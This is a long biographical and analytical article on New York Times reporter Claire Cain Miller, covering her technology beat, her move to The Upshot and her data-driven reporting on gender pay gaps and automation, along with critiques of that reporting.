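# Claire Cain Miller: Her Career and Reporting at The New York Times

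## Education, early jobs and the Silicon Valley years, to 2014

Claire Cain Miller is an American journalist who reports on gender, family and work for The New York Times. She joined the paper in 2008 and covered the technology industry from San Francisco. In 2014 she became a founding member of The Upshot, the Times section that explains policy, economics and daily life with data and charts. She has also written about automation there. She was on the Times team that won the 2018 Pulitzer Prize for public service for reporting on sexual harassment at work.

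### Education and the technology beat

Most of the biographical record consists of short notes by Miller or her employer and one staff announcement by an editor who had just recruited her. These sources are fairly reliable about where she worked, but they are poor evidence of how good her work was.

Miller earned a bachelor of arts at Yale and then a master's in journalism at the University of California, Berkeley, according to her guest biography at Key Step Media. She did research for Steven Brill, the journalist who founded The American Lawyer and Court TV, and worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank. David Leonhardt, the founding editor of The Upshot, mentioned both jobs in a March 2014 staff announcement, which Roush (2014) printed in full in *NYTimes tech reporter Miller joining Upshot*. Leonhardt gave no dates for them, but his wording puts both before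 her time at the business magazine Forbes, which she left for the Times.

At the Times she wrote for Business Day, the paper's business section. Her beat was Google, e-commerce and start-ups, according to the radio station WPR's guest page, *Claire Cain Miller*, which draws on her Times biography. She also wrote for the Science, Styles and National sections and the magazine. By Leonhardt's count, she had covered technology for almost six years when she left the beat. Twitter, one of the companies she covered, was growing so fast in 2010 that its co-founder gave up the chief executive's job, and by the autumn of 2013 it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

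### The Google story

The best-known episode of these years began with a front-page article in November 2010 about Google's struggle to keep its engineers. Google looked very strong at the time, but Miller described engineers there as "chafing under the growing bureaucracy", a phrase Leonhardt quoted when he retold the story in March 2014.

Moe (2010), in *Google brain drain?*, a post for the public-radio programme Marketplace, summarised the Times feature on 29 November. The feature reported that some top employees were leaving Google for Facebook, frustrated by the bureaucracy that had come with rapid growth. Google denied that it had a drain, and the article carried many of those denials. Eric Schmidt, then the chief executive, said, "We hire more people in a week than go to Facebook in its lifetime." That may well have been true, but it doesn't answer the feature's point about top employees,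 because a company can hire far more people than it loses and still lose the ones it most wants to keep.

Moe thought the most interesting detail was a sort of internal incubator, where employees could work on ideas for new businesses without leaving Google. It is also the hardest detail to reconcile with the denials, because a company that wasn't worried about losing ambitious engineers would have less reason to build one, though it might still want the new businesses.

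According to Leonhardt, a Google spokeswoman then called Miller's editor and demanded that the paper take her off the beat. The paper kept her on it. Less than two months after the article, Leonhardt added, Google announced that it was replacing its chief executive "in an attempt to reinvigorate the company".

Google announced on 20 January 2011 that Eric Schmidt would step down as chief executive, as Weintraub (2011) reported for Fortune the same day in *Google CEO Eric Schmidt to step down*. Larry Page, one of the two founders, would take over on 4 April, and Schmidt would stay as chairman. Schmidt wrote on the company blog that Page would lead product development and technology strategy, which he called Page's greatest strengths.

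The sequence of events does not show that the article brought about the change. Leonhardt's account could suggest that it did, but he did not write so. Google said the change was meant "to streamline decision-making and create clearer lines of responsibility and accountability", as quoted in domain-b's *Larry Page is Google's new CEO, Schmidt executive chairman* (2011). It announced the change alongside quarterly earnings that had risen 29 per cent, well above analysts' expectations, so weak results were not the obvious cause either.

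When Google reorganised its top management to speed up decisions, it was admitting to something close to the complaint Miller had reported from its engineers. This supports her reporting but doesn't show that she influenced the company, since Google's managers could see their own bureaucracy without reading about it in the paper. The telephone call is harder to weigh because the only account of it comes from a Times editor, writing for Times staff in praise of a colleague.

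### A founder, a surveillance programme and a board

Leonhardt also praised Miller's "delightful profile of a Twitter founder", without naming the founder. The most likely candidate is an article from the autumn of 2010 about Evan Williams, who that October had handed the chief executive's job to his chief operating officer, Dick Costolo, and moved to product strategy. Williams had explained in a blog post that he was happiest working on the product and that building things was his passion.

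The Times article looked to Williams's childhood for a fuller explanation. Williams told the paper that he had a "fierce desire to create things", to be independent and to prove himself, and that this had led him to reject authority, though never in a rebellious way. Instead, he tried to show people by doing everything himself. Sears (2010), in *Career Lessons From Twitter CEO's Self Demotion*, quoted the passage and asked whether a man with that history could take direction from Costolo or anyone else, a question the blog post would not have raised. Sears also repeated Williams's comparison of Twitter to a very tall sixth-grader, because the company's size led outsiders to overrate its maturity.

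In 2013 Miller reported on government surveillance. That June, news broke of Prism, a programme through which the US National Security Agency obtained data from internet companies. Facebook, Google and Microsoft quickly published denials. The Times reported over the following weekend what company insiders would concede, and Reason's *Tech Giants Lobby for Permission to Reveal Data on Government Surveillance Orders* presented that report alongside the denials. The insiders maintained that the companies had not given the agency direct access to their servers but did "comply with individual court orders", including orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs spying on foreign targets from within the United States.

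Direct access would let an agency search a company's machines itself, whereas under a court order the company finds the data and hands it over. A company that only complied with court orders could truthfully deny giving direct access, but readers would be wrong to take that denial to mean it did not cooperate. Several of the companies' statements also called for greater transparency, and the companies later lobbied for permission to publish data about the orders they received.

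The article by Miller that drew the loudest response was "Curtain Is Rising on a Tech Premiere With (as Usual) a Mostly Male Cast", published on 4 October 2013 as Twitter prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time. The Irish Times' *Fewer than 140 characters in Twitter* names her as its author. Business Insider's *Dick Costolo Just Called This Critic Of His All-Male, All-White Board* reproduces what she found. Every director was a white man. All the investors were men, as were all the executive officers except the general counsel, Vijaya Gadde, who had held the job for five weeks.

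Miller made the count herself, and anyone could check it against the company's filing. The accusation that made the article famous came from an interview with Vivek Wadhwa, a fellow at Stanford's Rock Center for Corporate Governance who was writing a book on women in technology. He called the all-male board "the elite arrogance of the Silicon Valley mafia" and asked how Twitter dared to go public without a single woman on it. In *Twitter unrepentant about being a boys club*, Wadhwa (2013) wrote that Miller had telephoned him a couple of days before the weekend quarrel that followed the article, and asked whether he thought it strange that Twitter had an all-male board and almost no women in management. The question was leading, and Wadhwa's views on the subject were already known.

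Costolo did not return the paper's calls before publication, according to Jezebel's *Twitter Is the Latest Tech Company With a Woman Problem*. On 5 October he responded on Twitter, calling Wadhwa "the Carrot Top of academic sources", after an American prop comedian, and the insult itself became news. Entrepreneur, the business magazine, printed the exchange that followed. Wadhwa told Costolo that the issue was not about checking a box, that Costolo had not done enough and that he had a responsibility to lead. Costolo replied that Wadhwa was missing his point. He argued that just checking a box gives people an easy way out and that the issues are much bigger than any one box.

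Costolo had a point about tokenism, but the argument that one woman is too few is a weak defence of a board with none. His other defence was that Twitter had been looking for a woman and had not found one. Miller reported the failed search in her article, then wrote a blog post naming 25 women in technology who might serve. The Irish Times columnist Karlin Lillington used the list to argue that anyone who looked beyond the usual circles could find candidates. The list makes it hard to argue that candidates were scarce, but it doesn't show whether any of the 25 would have accepted or whether Twitter had already approached some of them.

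Two months later, on 5 December, Twitter appointed Marjorie Scardino, the former head of the publisher Pearson, as the first woman on its board. KQED (2013), the San Francisco public broadcaster, noted that the company had faced wide criticism over the board, and that having so few women at the top was not unusual among Bay Area technology companies. The case that Miller's article influenced the company is stronger here than in the Google episode, because the appointment addressed the article's exact complaint and the public argument had been almost entirely about that complaint. But Costolo had said that the search was already under way, and by then Miller was one of many critics. Her article may have hurried the appointment, but the dates alone are not enough to show that it did.

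### The move to The Upshot

Leonhardt, a Pulitzer-winning economics columnist, had run the paper's Washington bureau before taking on The Upshot. The Times conceived the project when Nate Silver, the statistician whose election forecasts had drawn large audiences to its website, left for the sports network ESPN, so many commentators saw The Upshot as his replacement. Leonhardt rejected that description in an interview the day after the launch, Nieman Lab's *David Leonhardt says The Upshot won't replace Nate Silver* (2014). He wanted instead to find a way to give readers some of the many things Times reporters knew that never reached print.

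His plan, which the journalism institute Poynter (2014) reported on 13 March, started from an imagined conversation in which a reader could ask a journalist anything about the news. The reader might ask which parts of Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law, were working; whether Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, was really in danger of losing his seat; or whether it was better to buy a home or rent one. The tone was to be "conversational without being dumbed down". Others had the same idea that spring. Ezra Klein was preparing Vox, which would also explain the news, and Silver was about to relaunch his own site, FiveThirtyEight, at ESPN.

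The Upshot went live on 22 April 2014 with about fifteen full-time staff. The New York Times (2014) described it in a press release as a politics and policy website that would use data, graphics and technology to help readers understand the news, with charts and interactive features by the paper's graphics staff playing a central part. It was to cover politics, policy and economics, with particular emphasis on that year's elections, the state of the economy, economic mobility and health care (Poynter, 2014). Leonhardt explained the reasoning in his welcome note, writing that many people do not understand the news as well as they would like and want to be able to explain "the whys and hows" of it to friends, relatives and colleagues.

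Miller's assignment broadened that list. In the staff announcement of 18 March, Leonhardt described The Upshot's task as demystifying politics, policy and other subjects, including technology's role in the economy, culture and daily life. Technology was the first subject he gave her, and a predictable one. He wrote that she knew everyone who mattered in Silicon Valley, including people who were normally hard to reach, and that she would keep working from San Francisco.

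The second subject was gender, work and family, which was not among the launch priorities. Leonhardt wrote that he was interested in these issues, had long admired Miller's work and felt lucky to have her on the team. In the same announcement he singled out her Twitter board story, which had already combined the two subjects. She could report that story with a list of directors and phone calls, but regular coverage of who does which work, at home and for pay, would need evidence about millions of people. The Upshot was built around data of that kind.

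## Reporting on gender, work and family since 2014

At The Upshot, Miller's main subject shifted from technology companies to how people combine jobs with running a household. In her later Times biography, she calls gender "a topic I had always wanted to cover".

### How she builds an article

Miller's articles typically begin with a question readers might ask at home, such as how having a child affects a parent's pay. She looks for a relevant study or survey, interviews researchers and often includes people whose lives fit the pattern. Colleagues who specialise in data and graphics often work with her. In her biography, she writes that she uses data to understand "broad patterns in how we live" and tries to describe them conversationally, which is close to Leonhardt's plan for the whole section.

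In a 2017 interview that the Deccan Herald reprinted, Miller said that reporting on data is much like other reporting with "a little more Excel", and still consists of reading, talking to sources and writing. The Upshot's staff were trying to find the best format for each story instead of defaulting to 1,000 words and a photograph, so she also spent time on charts, artwork and layouts for phones.

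In the biography, Miller also writes that she considers the source, rigour and limitations of data, and often asks experts in the field to assess it. In two of her best-known early articles, however, every scholar she quotes is an author of research that the article relies on. Researchers can explain their own findings better than anyone, but someone else would be better placed to find flaws in them.

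### When women enter an occupation

One of the two is *As Women Take Over a Male-Dominated Field, the Pay Drops* (2016), which appeared online on 18 March and in the Sunday business section two days later. Miller noted that women's median annual earnings were about 20 per cent below men's and asked why progress was stalling. She suggested that employers may put a lower value on work done by women.

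Miller cited the Cornell economists Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn, who had found that differences in the kind of work men and women do accounted for 51 per cent of the pay gap, a larger share than in 1980. Their finding does not explain why the jobs women do pay less. Miller compared pairs of jobs that seemed to need similar skills or responsibility. Information technology managers, mostly men, earned 27 per cent more than human resources managers, mostly women. Janitors earned 22 per cent more than maids and housecleaners.

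Her headline came from a study by the sociologists Levanon, England and Allison (2009). *Occupational Feminization and Pay* tested two explanations for why mostly female jobs pay less. On the "devaluation" view, employers come to value a job less because women do it, and its pay falls. On the "queuing" view, employers prefer men and men take the best-paid jobs, so women get in mainly where pay has already fallen. Both views predict lower pay in mostly female jobs in any given year, so to separate them the researchers had to see whether pay or the share of women changed first.

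They used US census data for every decade from 1950 to 2000, covering salaried civilians aged 25 to 64. Because the census changed its job categories over the years, they ran the analysis on three classifications, the most detailed of which had 653 combinations of occupation and industry. In slightly simplified notation, their model for pay was:

$$W_{i,t} = \mu_t + \beta_1 \ln\frac{P_{i,t-10}}{1-P_{i,t-10}} + \beta_2 W_{i,t-10} + \gamma X_{i,t} + \alpha_i + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

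Here $W$ is the logarithm of the median hourly wage in occupation $i$, and $P$ is the share of women in it ten years earlier. $X$ stands for controls such as education, race and region, $\mu_t$ for whatever affected all occupations in a given year, and $\varepsilon$ for chance. The constant $\alpha_i$ absorbs anything about occupation $i$ that never changes. If devaluation is real, $\beta_1$ should be negative. The researchers ran the model separately on men's and women's wages. Otherwise an occupation's median could fall simply because it had more women, who might earn less than men in the same job.

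The estimates of $\beta_1$ ranged from −0.009 to −0.028, and all were statistically significant. For an occupation that goes from one-fifth to four-fifths female, this means a median wage roughly 2.5 to 7.5 per cent lower a decade later than it would otherwise have been. When the researchers swapped the variables to test queuing, they found no significant effect over the whole period, but they found some signs of one in the 1950s and, in some models, the 1990s.

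Miller's examples were far more dramatic than the study's average. Wages in recreation (work in parks and camps) fell by 57 percentage points as the field went from mostly male to mostly female. The fall was 43 points for ticket agents, 34 for designers, 21 for housekeepers and 18 for biologists. She attributed the recreation figure to "a complex formula" of Levanon's, which she did not explain. The use of percentage points suggests that he measured the wage against some other figure, but readers cannot tell which. The examples also reflect whatever else happened to those jobs over fifty years. They illustrate the direction of the effect well enough, but a reader who remembers only the 57 will overestimate its size.

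The study is better evidence of cause than data from a single point in time would be, since the change in women's share comes before the change in pay. It still can't rule out that the work itself changed. Miller wrote that the result held after controls for education, work experience, skills, race and geography, but the controls for experience and skills were weaker than her description suggests. The researchers acknowledged that they had no direct measure of how an occupation's skill demands changed over time, and used education and the returns to experience as rough substitutes. They also estimated experience from age and years of schooling, which doesn't account for time out of work. They acknowledged that employers might respond to women's arrival by simplifying the job first and cutting pay afterwards. They did not claim that devaluation explains most of the pay gap.

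The economist Jorgen Harris, in *Do Wages Fall When Women Enter an Occupation?*, later criticised this line of research for that weakness and tried to avoid it. Women's education rose steeply between 1960 and 2010 for reasons that had little to do with pay in any one job, and this changed the gender balance of some occupations more than others. Psychology was about equally popular with educated men and women in 1980, so a larger supply of educated women shifted its balance substantially. Physics and nursing, each already dominated by one sex, shifted less. Harris used the shifts predicted from the rise in education instead of the actual ones, so that changes in the jobs themselves would not bias the estimate.

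The result strongly supports Miller's headline. A ten-point rise in women's share lowered men's average pay by about 8 per cent and women's by about 7 per cent, and ten years later the loss for women had grown to 13 per cent. These effects are much larger than those Levanon and colleagues found, and larger even than the plain difference in pay between occupations with more and fewer women, which calls for some caution. They also do not show that employers simply pay less for the same work, because Harris counted every route by which women's entry could lower average pay, including shorter hours and the departure of the most skilled workers.

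Whether pay still "drops" as women enter an occupation depends on whether the analysis accounts for education. *A Second Look at the Process of Occupational Feminization and Pay Reduction*, a study of US data from 1960 to 2015, reports that the link between a larger share of women and lower pay weakened over time and was no longer significant in 2015. When the analysis accounts for education, however, the link grows stronger over time. Women were entering occupations that require a lot of education and usually pay well, which hid a growing pay penalty relative to that education. Miller's present-tense headline is therefore misleading about raw wages but fair about pay relative to education.

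Near the end of the article, Miller reported a proposal to encourage girls to become engineers and boys to become teachers. The proposal is somewhat at odds with the rest of the article. As Harris pointed out, if women entering a job lowers its pay, moving women into well-paid jobs will close less of the pay gap than today's wages suggest.

The Times also corrected the piece because Miller had written that Blau and Kahn attributed 9 per cent of the pay gap to pure discrimination, when the right figure was 38 per cent. The mistake was serious in an article about bias, though it weakened her argument.

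### Pay after parenthood

Miller's other early article, *The Motherhood Penalty vs. the Fatherhood Bonus* (2014), appeared on 6 September, four days after the report it drew on, *The Fatherhood Bonus and The Motherhood Penalty* (2014) by the sociologist Michelle Budig. Budig had followed Americans in a long-running national survey from 1979 to 2006. On average, men's earnings rose by more than 6 per cent when they became fathers and lived with the child, while women's fell by 4 per cent for each child. Low-income women lost 6 per cent per child, and women in the top tenth of earners lost nothing.

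Miller considered whether parents' own choices could explain this. Fathers' longer hours accounted for at most 16 per cent of their bonus, and mothers' moves to shorter hours or more family-friendly jobs for a quarter to a third of their penalty, according to the extracts that Childcare Canada reproduced. She wrote that research suggested most of the rest was discrimination. As evidence, she cited experiments by Shelley Correll, a Stanford sociologist. Correll and her colleagues sent hundreds of employers invented résumés, identical except for a line about a parent-teacher association. Employers called the mothers back half as often. In a laboratory version, participants offered mothers $11,000 less than childless women and $13,000 less than fathers.

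One of the article's comparisons is wrong. Miller wrote that childless, unmarried women earned 96 cents for every dollar a man earned, while married mothers earned 76. In Budig's report, the 96-cent figure is for unmarried women relative to unmarried men, and the 76-cent figure is for married mothers relative to married fathers. Married fathers earn more than other men, so part of the 20-cent difference comes from differences in men's pay. Both figures come from government labour statistics for full-time workers and, unlike Budig's own estimates, aren't adjusted for experience or education.

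Kay Hymowitz missed that slip but attacked the article on broader grounds in *Gender Gap Journalism*, a post for the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage. She argued that Miller was too quick to blame discrimination when mothers and fathers might want different things, and that researchers rarely control for preferences. She also pointed out that Miller had not mentioned that the laboratory participants were 192 undergraduates, who had probably never hired anyone.

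She was right about the undergraduates. The case on preferences is closer. Budig's method removes differences between people that stay the same over time, including how career-minded they are. It can't remove a wish for easier hours that begins when a baby is born, which is what Hymowitz had in mind. The résumé experiment handles this better, because invented applicants have no preferences. But it measures who gets a call, and most of a parent's pay depends on what happens after that. Budig acknowledged that her survey could not test whether employers favour fathers. The claim that most of the penalty is discrimination therefore combines an unexplained remainder in one set of data with a bias shown in another. That is a reasonable inference, but Miller's phrase "research suggests" made it sound more settled than it was.

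Hymowitz's better point was about marriage. In a paper published the month before, which Miller left out, Ipshita Pal and Jane Waldfogel had estimated the penalty at only 3 per cent for married mothers and 10.5 per cent for unmarried ones. If employers penalized women simply for being mothers, married mothers would probably lose more than that, although employers' attitudes may also have softened over the years. Marriage matters for men too. Budig's estimate of the fatherhood bonus fell from 11.6 to 6.2 per cent once she accounted for marriage, and Miller did report the smaller figure.

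Later research has placed more emphasis on fathers' earnings. *The Motherhood Penalty and the Fatherhood Premium*, from the Wellesley Centers for Women, found that college-educated women start out earning close to what college-educated men earn, but that by their early forties the pay gap is much wider than among less-educated workers. The paper attributes this largely to the steep rise in educated men's earnings early in their careers, and argues that fathers gain an advantage that mothers never make up. This fits the half of Miller's 2014 article about fathers, which drew less attention than the half about mothers.

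### Long hours and family policy

Devaluation also can't explain why women earn less than men in the same job. In the 2016 article Miller cited the Harvard economist Claudia Goldin, who had found that female physicians earned 71 per cent of what male physicians did, and female lawyers 82 per cent. One likely reason is that well-paid jobs require long, inflexible hours and penalise anyone who wants shorter or more flexible ones. Where pay rises faster than hours, a person who works sixty hours a week earns more than twice as much as one who works thirty. A couple with children then loses money by sharing the hours equally, and the woman usually cuts back. Miller returned to the subject in 2019 in "Women Did Everything Right. Then Work Got 'Greedy'".

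In November 2014, Miller discussed the stigma of paternity leave on public radio. According to WNYC's summary of the segment, fathers who take leave often get lower pay and fewer promotions, as mothers do. The fatherhood bonus therefore seems to reward men for being providers rather than for looking after a baby.

For a Times series called "The Primal Scream", Miller reported on mothers who had left work or cut their hours after schools and day care closed during the pandemic. She also covered rival proposals from President Biden and the Republican senator Mitt Romney to give parents money. In early 2021 she discussed these mothers on Fresh Air, the public-radio interview programme. That October, as Congress considered paid family leave, she returned to WNYC to explain its benefits.

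Miller had already suggested in her 2014 article that the length of leave matters. Budig had found in earlier work that publicly funded child care and moderately long paid leave shrink the motherhood penalty. The penalty was very high in Germany, where new mothers were customarily expected to stay away from work for more than a year. Miller cited Sweden as the better example. Hymowitz agreed that the Swedish pay gap was smaller but noted that it still grew from 15 to 21 per cent once children arrived. Together, these points suggest that policy can reduce the problem without removing it.

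### Abortion, boys and teenagers

After the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in June 2022, ending the constitutional right to abortion, Miller wrote about abortion with other Times reporters. One article, with Margot Sanger-Katz, explained mifepristone, a drug used in medication abortion. According to the article's summary on her Times page, more than half of people who have legal abortions in the United States use medication, as do three-quarters in Europe. It was the kind of plain service article Leonhardt had wanted from the start.

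Another article, written with Sanger-Katz and Ruth Igielnik, reported a poll in which 17 per cent of voters blamed Biden for the end of Roe. The reporters called the belief mistaken, and it was, since the court made the decision and Biden opposed it. But he was president at the time, and some of those voters may have meant that he failed to prevent it, a distinction that is hard to measure in a poll.

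According to a Deccan Herald interviewer's summary, Miller observed in a 2017 article about raising a feminist son that parents now tell daughters they can be anything, while people still encourage boys to be tough and masculine. By May 2025, boys and young men had become a subject of their own in her reporting, as a group in difficulty. These concerns are compatible, although the 2017 article treats narrow ideas of masculinity as the problem and the later reporting starts from how boys are doing. In her biography, Miller says that she writes about children and teenagers because the media seldom hear from them, and that she is especially interested in the pandemic's long-term effects on their education and mental health.

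### The 2018 Pulitzer Prize

According to The Pulitzer Prizes' *2018 Pulitzer Prizes* (2018), the Pulitzer board gave the 2018 prize for public service to The New York Times, for reporting led by Jodi Kantor and Megan Twohey, and to The New Yorker, for reporting by Ronan Farrow. They are the only reporters named in the citation. Kantor and Twohey had exposed the film producer Harvey Weinstein.

The entry covered more than that one investigation. The New York Times' *The Times Just Won 3 Pulitzers. Read the Winning Work* (2018) credits the paper's staff and lists articles on the television host Bill O'Reilly, the comedian Louis C.K., the restaurateur Ken Friedman, the media company Vice and women in technology. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Pulitzers get a new look, but old mainstays still dominate* (2018) adds a story about Ford factory workers in Chicago. None of these accounts names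 Miller.

Her biography at Key Step Media describes her as "part of a team" that won the prize for reporting on sexual harassment at work. The Times biography of a colleague, Katie Benner, has almost the same sentence, so it is probably the paper's standard wording. These biographies support the claim that Miller belonged to the winning team, but it would be wrong to call her an individual winner or to credit her with the Weinstein investigation. She doesn't mention the prize in her first-person biography.

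### Her present role

Miller remains a Times reporter, based on the West Coast, and mentors student journalists through The Times Corps, the paper's programme for college students from underrepresented groups. Her successive biographies show how her beat changed. The early one on WPR's site lists technology and its effects on daily life alongside gender, work and family. The Key Step Media version, written after the Pulitzer, lists "the future of work" instead of technology. In her first-person biography, she mentions technology only as a subject she covered in her first years at the paper. Her 2025 profile on the social network Bluesky listed her subjects as gender, families and education.

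## Reporting on automation, AI and jobs

At The Upshot, Miller kept writing about technology, but she focused more on the people whose work it changed than on the companies that made it. She published "As Robots Grow Smarter, American Workers Struggle to Keep Up" in 2014 and "Can an Algorithm Hire Better Than a Human?" in 2015. Her two best-known articles on automation came out about three months apart in the winter of 2016–17. In both, she wrote that automation had been a bigger long-term threat to American factory jobs than foreign trade, and her critics focused on that claim.

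### China or automation

Miller's *The long-term jobs killer is not China. It's automation* appeared on 21 December 2016, six weeks after Donald Trump won the presidency after promising to bring jobs back by restricting trade, offshoring and immigration. Miller opened with a Tennessee woman who had lost work to machines at a newspaper, in a factory and in filing. She then cited economists, including Lawrence Katz of Harvard, a former chief economist at the Labor Department, who told her that over the long haul automation had been "much more important — it's not even close".

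Miller acknowledged that trade had cost jobs. She cited an estimate by Daron Acemoglu and David Autor of MIT, among others, that trade with China caused a net loss of 2 million to 2.4 million jobs during the 2000s. Autor had also found that people in the places most affected by imports generally had higher unemployment and lower incomes for the rest of their lives. But he told her that automation had mattered far more over time and would eventually have eliminated the jobs lost to trade anyway.

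His opinion carries weight because he had helped document the damage from Chinese trade. But he gave it in an interview, and his published work supports it less clearly. According to City Journal, the magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, he and his co-authors on the China research found in 2015 that technological change shifted employment within sectors but did not reduce it overall. They also found that the effect of trade was growing while the effect of technology seemed to be fading.

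Steel was Miller's best example. The industry lost 400,000 workers, three-quarters of its workforce, between 1962 and 2005, yet its shipments did not decline. The economists Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker credited a new kind of plant, the minimill, and the effect held after they controlled for international trade and unionisation. If a quarter of the workers ship the same amount of steel, each ships four times as much, which roughly matches the rise from 260 to 1,100 tons per worker reported in City Journal. That rise took about forty years, though, so the slow decline in steel jobs doesn't explain why factories shed workers so quickly after 2000.

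Miller also cited an analysis from Ball State University that attributed roughly 13 per cent of manufacturing job losses to trade and the rest to automation. It rests on a short calculation. Employment equals output divided by output per worker, so one can work out how many people factories would have needed in 2010 if productivity had stayed at its 2000 level:

$$\text{jobs attributed to productivity} = \frac{Q_{2010}}{A_{2000}} - \frac{Q_{2010}}{A_{2010}}$$

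Here $Q$ is output and $A$ is output per worker. Ball State put the first term at 20.9 million workers and the second, actual employment, at 12.1 million, a difference of 8.8 million jobs.

This formula counts jobs as lost whenever productivity rises, even if employment rises too. City Journal applied it to the 1960s and got 7 million jobs "destroyed", although factory employment rose over the decade because output grew by 62 per cent. The labour economist Susan Houseman has also argued that such calculations can't identify what caused the losses.

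The objection is sound. The formula takes output as given, but the main puzzle after 2000 is why output grew so slowly, and imports are one obvious possible cause. Miller added that, according to Ball State's analysis, technology had hit computer and electronics makers hardest. That finding is also shaky, because measured productivity in that industry can rise when chips get faster, even if making last year's chip would take just as many workers as before.

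Ball State also compared 2000 with 2010, a short period for an article about the long term and one that includes the surge in Chinese imports. The Carnegie Endowment (2015), a foreign-policy think tank, cited an estimate that Chinese imports alone accounted for a quarter of the manufacturing jobs lost between 1990 and 2007, nearly twice Ball State's share for all trade. Carnegie attributed much of the remaining three-quarters to automation. Miller's headline could therefore still be right without the Ball State figure, but automation's lead over trade would look much smaller.

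She listed remedies from labour economists: retraining, stronger unions, more public-sector jobs, a higher minimum wage, a bigger tax credit for low earners and, for the next generation, more college degrees. A White House report released the day before had called for better education and wage insurance. Miller noted that Trump had said he would pursue few of these policies. Most of them would help workers who lost jobs to imports as much as those who lost them to machines. The debate over what caused the job losses matters more for tariffs, which do not address automation.

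### The robots paper

On 28 March 2017, Miller published *Evidence that robots are winning the race for American jobs*, about a working paper by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University. The paper had not yet been published in a journal, and its figures could still change. Miller opened with the pair's change of mind. A year earlier, they had written in a theoretical paper that automation would probably create enough new and better jobs for employment and wages to recover. When they looked at data, they were surprised to find very little growth in other occupations to offset the losses in manufacturing.

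Acemoglu and Restrepo compared commuting zones, which are areas that approximate local labour markets. They inferred how exposed each zone was to robots from the industries its people worked in. In simplified form, the exposure of zone $c$ is:

$$E_c = \sum_i s_{c,i}\, r_i$$

Here $s_{c,i}$ is the share of the zone's workers in industry $i$, and $r_i$ is the number of robots that industry added per thousand workers. A zone full of car plants therefore scores higher than a zone of offices. The economists then checked whether employment and wages did worse between 1990 and 2007 in zones with high scores.

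This comparison shows how much worse Detroit did than places with few robots, but not what robots did to the whole country, because cheaper cars may create jobs for steelmakers or taxi drivers elsewhere. To get a national figure, Acemoglu and Restrepo had to add a model of trade between the zones.

Miller reported that in an isolated area, each extra robot per thousand workers lowered employment by 6.2 workers and wages by 0.7 per cent, while nationally the reductions were three workers and 0.25 per cent. In the version of the paper that the Journal of Political Economy published in 2020, the national employment effect was still about three workers, or 0.2 percentage points of the employment rate, but the wage effect was larger, at 0.42 per cent.

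Miller explained the difference between local and national effects well, using Detroit as her example, but only late in the article. Near the top she gave only the larger numbers, writing that "up to six workers lost their jobs" for every robot per thousand workers. She also blamed robots for up to 670,000 lost manufacturing jobs, the top of a range that started at 360,000. According to City Journal, only half of those jobs were in manufacturing.

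Autor was the only economist Miller quoted on the paper who had not written it, and she identified him as a collaborator of Acemoglu's. He praised the paper's care but did not think it "the last word on its subject". Miller wrote that it appeared to be the first study to quantify large, direct, negative effects of robots. She did not mention a 2015 study from the Centre for Economic Performance in London, described in City Journal, that linked robots to faster productivity growth between 1993 and 2007 but found no effect on overall manufacturing employment.

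### The critics

In *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, a report for the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens attacked the coverage of the paper. They quoted Miller's sentence that the paper "adds to the evidence" that automation, more than trade or offshoring, "has been the bigger long-term threat to blue-collar jobs". In a footnote, however, Acemoglu and Restrepo had put the effect of robots on employment at only a third of the effect of trade with China. Because most of the growth in Chinese imports came late in the period, Mishel and Bivens calculated that the yearly effect of trade with China between 1999 and 2007 was about four times that of robots.

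They wrote that this "flatly contradicts" the Times, but taken literally, it doesn't. Miller never wrote that the paper had found robots to be worse than China. Her sentence was about automation, which includes much more than industrial robots, and about the long term, not just 17 years.

But "adds to the evidence" is hard to defend. The paper's own comparison of robots with Chinese trade supports the opposite conclusion, so her long-term claim needs other evidence. Widening the subject from robots to automation in general doesn't help, because Acemoglu and Restrepo found that other investment in information technology had a neutral or even positive effect on employment. Miller left out both findings. In the next sentence she reported that the robot effect remained strong after the researchers controlled for imports. That control separates the effect of robots from that of trade but doesn't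 show which is larger, and a reader who had just seen the two ranked could easily think it did.

Mishel and Bivens also thought the losses were small. Spread over 17 years, 670,000 jobs come to about 40,000 a year, or roughly 2 per cent of the country's annual net job growth in recent years. This is a good answer to a headline about robots winning a race, but it is less fair to the article, since "large" was the researchers' own word and the critics accepted the local estimates as high-quality. A yearly national average also doesn't show how concentrated the losses were. In another article that year, Acemoglu and Restrepo called the losses so far "limited" but expected much larger ones if robots spread as predicted.

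Another weakness of the national total is that it depends on Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, which assumes that the economy was at full employment in both 1990 and 2007 and that labour markets are perfectly competitive. Mishel and Bivens considered both assumptions unrealistic, though they conceded that dropping them could make the effect of robots look worse. Miller reported the total without telling readers that it depended on a model.

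On his blog, Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, objected to a different passage. Miller had written that the paper helped explain why productivity wasn't increasing if machines were replacing workers, and had noted that it was rising faster in manufacturing than elsewhere. Baker replied that it almost always does, and that the puzzle was why productivity growth had slowed. It had slowed in manufacturing too, he wrote, from 2.9 per cent a year in the second half of the twentieth century to less than 1.2 per cent over the previous decade and less than 0.5 per cent over the previous five years. He was right, and the word "long-term" doesn't answer his objection, because the puzzle was about recent years. If robots had been replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should have been rising quickly.

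Baker's other objection concerned the 3.4 million manufacturing jobs lost between December 2000 and December 2007. Productivity had grown substantially from 1970 to 2000 with very little loss of factory jobs, because output grew too. The new factor after 2000 was the trade deficit, which peaked at nearly 6 per cent of GDP. He concluded that trade was almost certainly the more important cause of the losses after 2000.

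The losses Baker described don't directly contradict Miller's claim, because hers concerned the long term and they took place over seven years. But that distinction is a weaker defence given how many of the jobs disappeared in those years. Manufacturing employment fell from 19.3 million in 1979 to 12.1 million in 2013, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and the losses Baker described equal nearly half of that net decline. City Journal makes the same case with growth rates. Manufacturing productivity grew by 3.1 per cent a year from 1950 to 2000 and by 3.3 per cent from 2000 to 2016, while output growth fell from 3.6 per cent to 1.1 per cent. Those productivity figures are hard to reconcile with Baker's, and City Journal acknowledges that results vary with the measure and the years chosen. In both sets of figures, productivity growth did not speed up enough to explain the sudden losses.

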